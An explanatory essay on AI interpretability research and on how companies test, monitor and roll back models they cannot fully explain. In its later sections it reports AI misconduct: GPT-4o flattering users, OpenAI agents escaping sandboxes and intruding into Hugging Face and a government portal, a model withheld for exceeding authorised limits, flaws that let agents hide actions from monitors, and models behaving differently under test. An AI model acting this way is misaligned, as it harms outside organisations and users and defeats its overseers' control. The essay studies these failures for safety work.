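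In all the rival accounts, the network places numbers on circles and combines several frequencies. The accounts differ mainly over how it gets from two points on a circle to a sum. So the explanation seems settled in outline but not in detail. But nearly three years after the original paper, specialists were still revising their account of a tiny network doing clock arithmetic.

Researchers have also made some progress on deriving a model's behaviour from its training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses mathematically why training a two-layer network from random weights reliably produces these circles. Builders' inability to derive what a model will do is therefore not inevitable. But everyone who studied these networks already knew the rule for addition and could recognise it in an unfamiliar form. Nobody can write down the rule for a tactful reply to a grieving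 customer, so researchers don't know what to look for inside a model that writes one.

### What works on large models

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task. Large models are harder to analyse, partly because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Chicago Booth gives the example of a neuron that is active for both legal contracts and medieval history. Researchers therefore use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as combinations of "features" from a much larger set, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

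Some of what researchers have found in large models looks like the addition network. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, describe research in which language models represented weekdays and months as points on circles and used the circles for calendar arithmetic. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites a study in which models represented numbers along a spiral and added them by rotation. Researchers evidently learned something about real models from the toy case, even if calendar arithmetic is a very small part of what people use those models for.

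Researchers can also alter a model's behaviour by changing its internal computations. Pierucci and colleagues report that one team identified a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less, and adding it made the model refuse more. This shows that the direction helps cause refusals, but doesn't explain how the model distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones.

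Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues presented in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), come closer to explaining how a model reaches an answer. The researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute built from features that people could label, then traced how those features influenced one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The graph is a real explanation because it correctly predicts what happens under changed conditions. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only a minority of the prompts they tried, and the substitute doesn't match the original model perfectly.

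Two more recent methods connect a model's activations to words. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to write particular words later, and call these patterns J-space. J-space is only the part of the model's activity that can affect what it writes, so the method may reveal little about the rest. Natural language autoencoders instead turn activations into a written description and then try to rebuild the activations from it. The more closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, the more information the description must contain. But even if the match is close, people may understand the description differently from how the rebuilding network uses it.

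Several of these explanations correctly predicted what an intervention would do, so the models are not impenetrable. But the results don't refute the strong claim that no expert can explain why a frontier model behaves as it does across the range of things people use it for. Researchers can explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but they have no graph of how it would negotiate a lease for a customer.

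In the same April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that interpretability research is urgent. He thought researchers might develop something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, but he worried that companies would deploy extremely capable models before anyone could check what goes on inside them. He described this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. His argument depends heavily on when such models arrive. If they are decades away, researchers have plenty of time, but if they are a year away, a method that takes five years to develop won't be ready.

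In an October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, most AI researchers didn't expect that users would be able to know the true reasons for the choices of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028. Knowing the true reasons meant that the AI correctly explains its own decision-making in a way people can understand.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
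| Even odds | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

They were somewhat more hopeful about 2043, when the median respondent saw an even chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Both questions are about AI systems explaining themselves, so researchers with good tools might be able to explain a system's behavior even if the system can't. The reasoning that many models now write out before answering is becoming a less dependable guide to how they reach their answers, though it may look like the kind of explanation the survey covered.

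### The case against mechanistic interpretability

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers are looking for explanations at the wrong level. When a system has huge numbers of interacting parts, scientists generally do better by studying patterns in the whole. Meteorologists predict the weather without following each molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without listing what every neuron contributed.

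The article also argues that a short explanation of a large model may not exist. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do it too. A summary of only the main patterns leaves out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

The addition network tests this argument. A single formula with five frequencies replaced most of its 227,000 weights, and the network's loss improved when the researchers removed what the formula left out. So a short explanation can exist even when training produces a large network. But addition follows a simple rule, unlike most of what people want AI to do. The article quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved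 the problem long ago. The argument therefore seems strong against a complete one-page explanation of a frontier model. It's much weaker against explanations of particular outputs, since explaining why a model answered "Austin" doesn't require summarising the whole model.

The article's other main argument is based on the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model, but some barely changed when researchers randomized the values in whole layers of the model, so they can't have shown what the model had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to a different kind when researchers switched to another collection of text. DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, but those components worked less well after a slight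 change in the task's format. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

In each of these failures, someone found a pattern that made sense to people and took it for what the model was doing, and a further test showed that this was wrong or only partly right. The failures are a good reason to distrust any explanation that nobody has tried to disprove. But they aren't evidence that every explanation will fail, because the tests caught the mistakes, and Nanda and colleagues' account of addition passed much tougher tests.

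A few months later, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answered sceptics of interpretability in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which should make them easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, similarly notes that researchers can measure every part of a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They are right that this is better access than biologists have. Complete access solves the problem of getting the data, but the critics are mostly worried about summarising it.

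Potts lists cases in which interpretability improved models. In 2013, researchers designed a better image classifier by using a method that showed which inputs mattered. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text, later led to better designs for a rival type of network. These cases show that it is an exaggeration to say interpretability has produced almost no benefit. However, Potts counts a wide range of analysis as interpretability, including informal studies of how attention behaves, so some of his examples would probably not sway a critic who objects only to tracing circuits.

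Potts is closer to the critics on the separate question of whether engineers need mechanistic explanations to build safe systems. He concedes that he has no success story for interpretability in safety. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no one found a circuit responsible. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on testing its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

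A year later, interpretability researchers were still worried about their lack of practical impact. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) blame the field's habits as well as the difficulty of the problem. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone could use it, and many study small models predicting a single fragment of text. They also often fail to compare their methods with simpler ones. On AxBench, a benchmark that makes this comparison, prompting or further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Outsiders also can't use most interpretability methods on many of the most powerful models, because the methods need the models' weights and companies keep those private.

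In the same paper, Orgad and colleagues give examples of work that had practical results, though they say such successes are a small fraction of the literature. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. A robotics team used them to discard harmful examples and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original data. Another team extracted chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players, and Anthropic examined Claude's internal activations as part of a safety audit. These examples still seem more informative than the general argument about complexity, because they show that a partial explanation can be useful.

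The AI Frontiers article proposes representation engineering as an alternative to tracing circuits. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The author has worked on this approach, so the comparison isn't neutral. The approach does have a real advantage: an engineer can test whether strengthening the honesty pattern reduces false statements before she understands the mechanism. But if the model starts making false statements in a new kind of situation, the adjustment may not show why.

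Other researchers want to make models easier to interpret instead of decoding them afterwards. Chicago Booth describes a small module that Bryon Aragam and colleagues attach to an existing model. The module turns some of what the model has learned into a few adjustable settings. If one setting controls colour, changing it should change only the colour of an image. People can then understand these settings well, but the rest of the model may be as opaque as before.

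### Explanations that people may be unable to state

Demichelis doubts that a complete explanation is possible even in principle. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and the linguist can't tell which from the pointing alone. A network that has learned to output "wolf" for snowy pictures faces the same ambiguity, as do the engineers who try to work out what it is responding to. Demichelis adds that an explanation, like a map, has to leave things out to be useful.

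He is probably right that no explanation will be complete, but nobody needs a complete one. An engineer can test the classifier on photos of a husky on grass and a wolf in a car park, and she will learn a lot about whether it is responding to the animal or the snow. She may never rule out every alternative, but this is true of explanations in any science, and people still understand a good deal about subjects such as the weather.

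Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might use a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. They call such a distinction a xeno-representation and its study xeno-interpretability. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears reliably with certain texts and changes the model's answers whenever they strengthen it, but they can't find anything the texts have in common. They could locate the pattern, measure it and switch it off without being able to say what it means. Pierucci and colleagues want to distinguish being able to find and control a pattern from understanding it, which is useful even if xeno-representations turn out to be rare.

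Pierucci and colleagues base part of their case on mathematics. A property divides a model's possible internal states into those that have it and those that don't. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but if there are infinitely many possible states, no such list can cover all the ways of dividing them, so some properties must lack a description. This is correct for an idealised model, but a real one runs on a computer with finitely many states, so a long enough list of states could describe any property. The mathematics also doesn't show that trained models use any of the properties that people can't describe, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle this.

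Such experiments will be hard to interpret, because a pattern that nobody can describe today might be beyond human concepts, or researchers might not have found the right description yet. The addition network's activity would have looked senseless to anyone who didn't think to check it for waves, yet explaining it took only school trigonometry. People also pick up new distinctions. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the difference in a minute.

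A pattern in a model's behaviour that nobody has yet described correctly could make safety testing less reliable, because companies test for behaviour that people can specify, such as deception or seeking power. If a model treats two situations differently because of a distinction that its testers don't recognise, they may test it thoroughly in one and never think to test it in the other.

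## Engineering systems that are not fully understood

Companies release models without a complete explanation of how they work. Their engineers change something, test whether the model got better, and undo the change if it didn't. In the same way, a baker who knows no chemistry can find out that dough improves overnight in the fridge. This method catches many faults, but only if somebody notices that the result is worse.

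### Changing a model by experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic engineers added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line limited the agent to 25 words between actions and 100 words for a final response, unless the task needed more.

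The basic way to judge such a change is to run the model with and without the new line on the same tasks and keep everything else fixed. Any difference in the scores then comes from the line or from chance, since models choose their words partly at random. Small differences take a lot of tasks to detect. If the model normally succeeds on a share p of the tasks, and engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop of d at the usual 5% significance level, each version has to attempt about

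n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / d²

tasks. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, it takes about 3,700 tasks to detect a drop of three percentage points, and a hundred times as many to detect a drop of 0.3 points. (Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers somewhat.)

Engineers also run regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what earlier versions did, such as answering in the user's language. They can add a test when users report a new kind of failure, but the tests mostly cover failures that somebody has already seen or imagined. Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks and found no regressions.

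If a change passes, companies often release it first to employees and then to a small group of customers. Engineers call this group a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. In an A/B test, they compare customers on the new version with customers still on the old one.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google. It argues that engineers have to monitor a system in use as well as test it, because tests can't establish that it works when the world around it keeps changing. One check is whether the system's predictions match reality on average. If a filter marks 40% of messages as spam but people consider only 20% of all messages spam, something has gone wrong. The paper also recommends setting limits on what a system may do, with an alarm when it reaches one, though neither check identifies the cause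 of a problem.

When monitoring turns up a problem, engineers can roll back to the old version. Anthropic released the length limit on 16 April. While investigating complaints from users, its engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April without needing to know why a cap on words made the model worse at programming.

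### Why faults are hard to isolate

Engineers who know a system has got worse may still have trouble finding the fault. Sculley and colleagues summed up the reason as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Programmers try to divide ordinary software into parts they can repair separately. Training a model makes this separation harder because it adjusts each weight to suit all the other weights and all the inputs as they were during training, including any errors in them.

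Suppose the tomato grower weighs every crate on two scales. Scale A reads 2 kg too high and scale B reads 2 kg too low, but the grower doesn't know this. A model learns to estimate the true weight from the two readings, and the best it can do is average them, which cancels the errors. If a technician then repairs scale A, the model's estimates will be 1 kg too low.

| Situation | Scale A | Scale B | Weights on A and B | Estimate for a 20 kg crate |
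|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 22 kg | 18 kg | 0.5 and 0.5 | 20 kg |
| After the repair | 20 kg | 18 kg | 0.5 and 0.5 | 19 kg |
| After retraining | 20 kg | 18 kg | 1 and 0 | 20 kg |

Repairing scale A has made the estimates worse. An engineer looking for the cause will find that scale A is accurate and the model is unchanged. The fault is in scale B, which nobody touched and which has been wrong all along. Retraining the model to ignore scale B fixes the estimates, so the repair to A ends up changing the weight on B.

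Sculley and colleagues describe the same danger in large companies, where one team may correct an input without telling the team whose model has adapted to the error. Their rule also covers the choice of training data, the training settings and nearly anything else an engineer might adjust. Splitting a system into several models and combining their outputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Such combinations often work because the models make different mistakes. Improving one model can therefore make the whole system less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the other models.

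Testing each change separately isn't enough, because changes can interact. Ten changes form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. A team can test each change alone and then all ten together, but if the ten together do badly, the team may need many more runs to find out which ones are responsible.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

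The update combined several changes, including ones to the model's memory and to how recent its data was. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. Another change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that decide which answers reinforcement learning makes more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

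Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

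OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as coding, mathematics and personality, gave generally good results. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. Nothing in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had people researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI chose to go by the good results rather than its testers' unease, and released the update.

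The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault. It measured whether people liked the answers, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that flatters people will do well on that measure, so the fault appeared as an improvement in the results. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

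OpenAI was able to restore the old model before it could explain what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May said that several changes may each have contributed, and described this as an early assessment. Until OpenAI settled the question, it could not know which of the changes were safe to use again.

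OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the test metrics look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

A few months later, Anthropic's users complained that Claude had got worse. This time the cause was in the software that runs the models, and the weights were fine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults:

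| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 September, with the last platforms following later |
| A faulty setting corrupted the output | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, later for others |

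The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the fault much more common, and it affected 16% of them in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed none.

The fault would have been hard to detect with standard tests in its early weeks. Suppose the wrong server lowers the chance of a good answer from 70% to 50%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, and by the earlier formula, detecting this reliably would take about 1.3 million questions per version. With 16% affected, the average falls by 3.2 points, which takes about 3,200 questions per version to detect. Even then, the test may miss the fault entirely unless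 its questions go through the same servers as customers' requests.

The third fault closely resembles the repaired scale. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its system occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. Engineers later found that different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different words as most likely. In August 2025 they fixed this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. With the workaround gone, the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on such things as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were switched on.

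Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. According to the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the root causes, 38 days after the first fault began. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

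In spring 2026, three more changes affected different users at different times, and Claude Code seemed to get worse in the same confusing way. One was the limit on words. Another, on 4 March, reduced the default amount of reasoning, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones. The third, on 26 March, was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments hid its effects from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause.

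These faults were in the product around the model, so one might not expect the new tests Anthropic designed for its servers in 2025 to catch them. Still, both investigations started with complaints from users.

Anthropic could trace the agent's forgetfulness to a specific piece of code because people or their tools had written that code to do a particular job. OpenAI, however, had only a list of changes that had probably combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

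### The dispute over alchemy

Researchers were already arguing about this way of working in 2017. That December, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received a test-of-time award for an earlier paper at the conference now called NeurIPS, and Rahimi used his acceptance speech to say that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). According to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Rahimi complained that researchers didn't know why some algorithms worked and others failed, and had no rigorous way to choose between designs.

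Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, found the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would succeed, even though the networks worked well in practice. He compared researchers who use only the methods they can analyse to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

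LeCun's side of the argument about progress has held up better. The language models that companies now sell came from the practice he was defending, and researchers would have lost a great deal by waiting for a theory. But his examples show that people can invent useful things without a theory, not that they can know when those things will fail. Early steam engines sometimes exploded. Engineers made boilers safer with better materials, safety valves and inspections. To do this, they needed to know a fair amount about how boilers burst, but they didn't need a complete theory of heat.

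Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by someone who teaches cryptography, compares alchemy with cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. This comparison is less favorable to LeCun's position. People trusted the Vigenère cipher, which encodes messages with a repeated keyword, for about three centuries because nobody they knew of could break it in general, until a method for doing so became public. A long record of success is weak evidence that a system is safe when somebody is trying to make it fail.

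LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their exchange suggests. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding and told Rahimi to work on it. The following April, Rahimi and his collaborators presented a paper with examples of the problem and suggestions for making research more rigorous.

### Intellectual debt

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain says that people take on "intellectual debt" when they rely on answers that work without knowing why they work. He modelled the term on technical debt, which programmers incur when they write code hastily and have to spend more time maintaining it later. With intellectual debt, people benefit from an answer immediately but may have trouble later if it fails in a new situation and nobody knows why.

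Aspirin shows that a drug can be worth using before anyone understands how it works. Chemists at Bayer made it in a pure form in 1897, and people took it for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Refusing it until then would have left many people with headaches it could have relieved. The explanation was still valuable, because prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, and Vane's discovery helped to explain why aspirin can cause bleeding there.

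In the early 1980s, American studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Doctors had been giving aspirin to feverish children for decades without anyone noticing the danger. The researchers found the link by comparing children who had fallen ill with others who hadn't. Vane's explanation was about ten years old by then, but it had not led anyone to predict the link. Knowing how a drug works in general doesn't reveal everything it can do, and careful observation can uncover a danger that nobody can explain.

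Relying on a language model without fully understanding it is riskier than relying on aspirin that way, because the model changes often. An aspirin tablet today contains the same molecule as one from 1900, so every patient adds to the evidence about it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. After each update, some of what people had learned about the model might no longer have been true. If chemists had altered aspirin every few months and kept the name, doctors might have taken much longer to notice the link with Reye's syndrome.

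### Whether reliability requires an explanation

Engineers can reasonably argue that they can rely on a model without being able to explain it if its past tests were representative of what it will face and conditions stay similar enough for the results to remain valid. They would also need to be able to notice any failures in time and reverse them.

A model can pass a perfectly representative test and still make many serious mistakes if enough people use it. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a serious mistake, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing the test (0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025. If each had asked one question a week, a 0.3% failure rate would have meant 1.5 million serious mistakes a week.

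Engineers choose test questions they think matter rather than sampling at random, and before April 2025 OpenAI's release tests contained none on sycophancy. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and adding more questions doesn't fix that. If engineers could explain what the model was responding to, they would have a better idea of which situations to test.

Companies can keep a model and its software fixed, but they have much less control over how people use it. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year before, and that it hadn't made this use a priority. Flattery could do much more harm when someone asks about stopping medication than when they ask about a poem. The model's weakness became more serious as its uses changed, and tests based on the previous year's conversations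 would have understated it.

If change of this kind is gradual, engineers can detect it through monitoring and write new tests. They have more trouble when a company suddenly gives a model new tools, because the model's behavior in chat conversations is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent with network access.

AI companies have an uneven record of noticing failures quickly. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible. In August, OpenAI learned of an intrusion into an Australian government portal that had taken place in June. It was much faster to catch a September incident in which a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI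 strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

| Failure | When it began | When the company identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | By 4 September | Up to 30 days |
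| Australian government portal | June 2026 | August | One to three months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | A week after the attack ended |
| Model in training reaches the internet | 20 September 2026 | The same day | 15 minutes |

OpenAI has also run the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but the engineers who built the system already knew about the attack. The September result is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do.

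Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they hadn't verified this.

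Seeing a failure quickly is also of limited use if nobody can undo the damage. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it couldn't undo the effects of advice people had already followed. Shutting down an agent that has broken into another company's computers doesn't reverse the intrusion either. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

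The argument is therefore fairly strong for a chatbot that drafts letters, because a person reads each letter and can throw it away. It's much weaker for an agent that can act on other people's computers before anyone checks what it is doing. Engineers can still limit the harm from failures they can't predict or explain by cutting the agent off from the internet.

They still have to understand the barrier, though, and people know more about networks than about what goes on inside large models, but not everything. When OpenAI had teams of agents attack its restricted environments, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which let some of the agents reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data.

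### Pauses, safety cases and assessed understanding

By August 2026, OpenAI no longer relied only on fixing problems after release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In early September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend.

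OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after the incident of 20 September. It repaired the weaknesses its agents had found and restricted internet access, then resumed training on 1 October. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Those tests covered only the attacks OpenAI tried, with the agents it had at the time.

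OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave the model as an example of one the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had made the opposite decision about GPT-4o in April 2025, when the tests looked good but a few testers felt uneasy. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was clearer because the model had failed tests. We don't yet know whether OpenAI would hold back a valuable model on its testers' unease alone.

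On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are common in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case sets out a claim, such as that a reactor will shut down if its cooling fails, and supports it with arguments and evidence that other people can check. A list of passed tests doesn't explain why those tests should be enough. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in those industries, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

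The initial guidelines are more practical and include live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, records that agents can't alter, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the company has to stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI said in its November statement that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public.

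A company could satisfy all these requirements without anyone understanding the documents. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warned in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that safety cases could stop being evidence that people understand the system. People used to need that understanding to write a good safety case. Now they may have to write it in a hurry, and an AI system can produce a coherent argument that nobody has thought through.

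Barrett and colleagues want companies to use two documents to assess how well a system is understood. One explains why the available knowledge is sufficient for the decision. It has to show that the safety argument is coherent, supported by evidence, and consistent with what people outside the project know. It also has to identify the argument's simplifications and show that they are accurate enough for the purpose. For example, engineers who treat two monitoring systems as independent would have to defend that assumption.

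In the other document, the person who makes the decision has to show that she can explain the safety case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and that she can do the same for the system, the decision and the way the company has framed the decision. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters. She can record a feeling of unease too, which would have been useful to OpenAI's testers in April 2025, because unease may be a sign of an objection nobody has found yet.

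Barrett and colleagues have so far tried the method only on paper, applying it to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write safety-critical code and to the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the design of the system as well as the argument for its safety. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them. It is unknown whether an executive under pressure to release a model would answer honestly or would learn to write convincing answers with help from the same model.

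The method also doesn't require anyone to explain how a model works internally. A decision-maker could show that she thoroughly understands the safeguards and write in her list that nobody knows how the model decides what to refuse. She would then have to argue, under her own name, that releasing the model is acceptable anyway.

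## Understanding code that AI has written

No one writes a model's weights by hand, but the programs around the model are written in languages designed for people to read, so engineers could in principle understand all of that code. When Claude Code began losing earlier context, Anthropic eventually traced the problem to a bug. In practice, programmers were losing track of large programs long before AI could write code.

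### Programs that outlive their programmers

In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1976), a computer scientist at MIT, called the programmer the only lawgiver of the universes he creates, because computers obey their instructions so completely. But he didn't think this control lasted. In another chapter of the same book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described large systems that teams had built over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of the people who wrote it had left or moved on to other work, and no one person or small group still understood how it worked. People who can't check what a system does have to trust it, and *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, argues that systems that no one understands are closely linked to this need for trust.

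Someone had understood each part of those old systems while writing it, but a coding agent can produce a part that no person has ever understood.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur considered the main product of programmers' work to be a theory of the program, which they take with them when they leave. A programmer who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, say why each part of the program is the way it is, and see how to fit a requested change into the existing design. With a payroll program, she might know which union agreement the overtime rule comes from, why the program rounds once a month instead of once a day, and where to add a rule that lets staff exchange holidays for pay.

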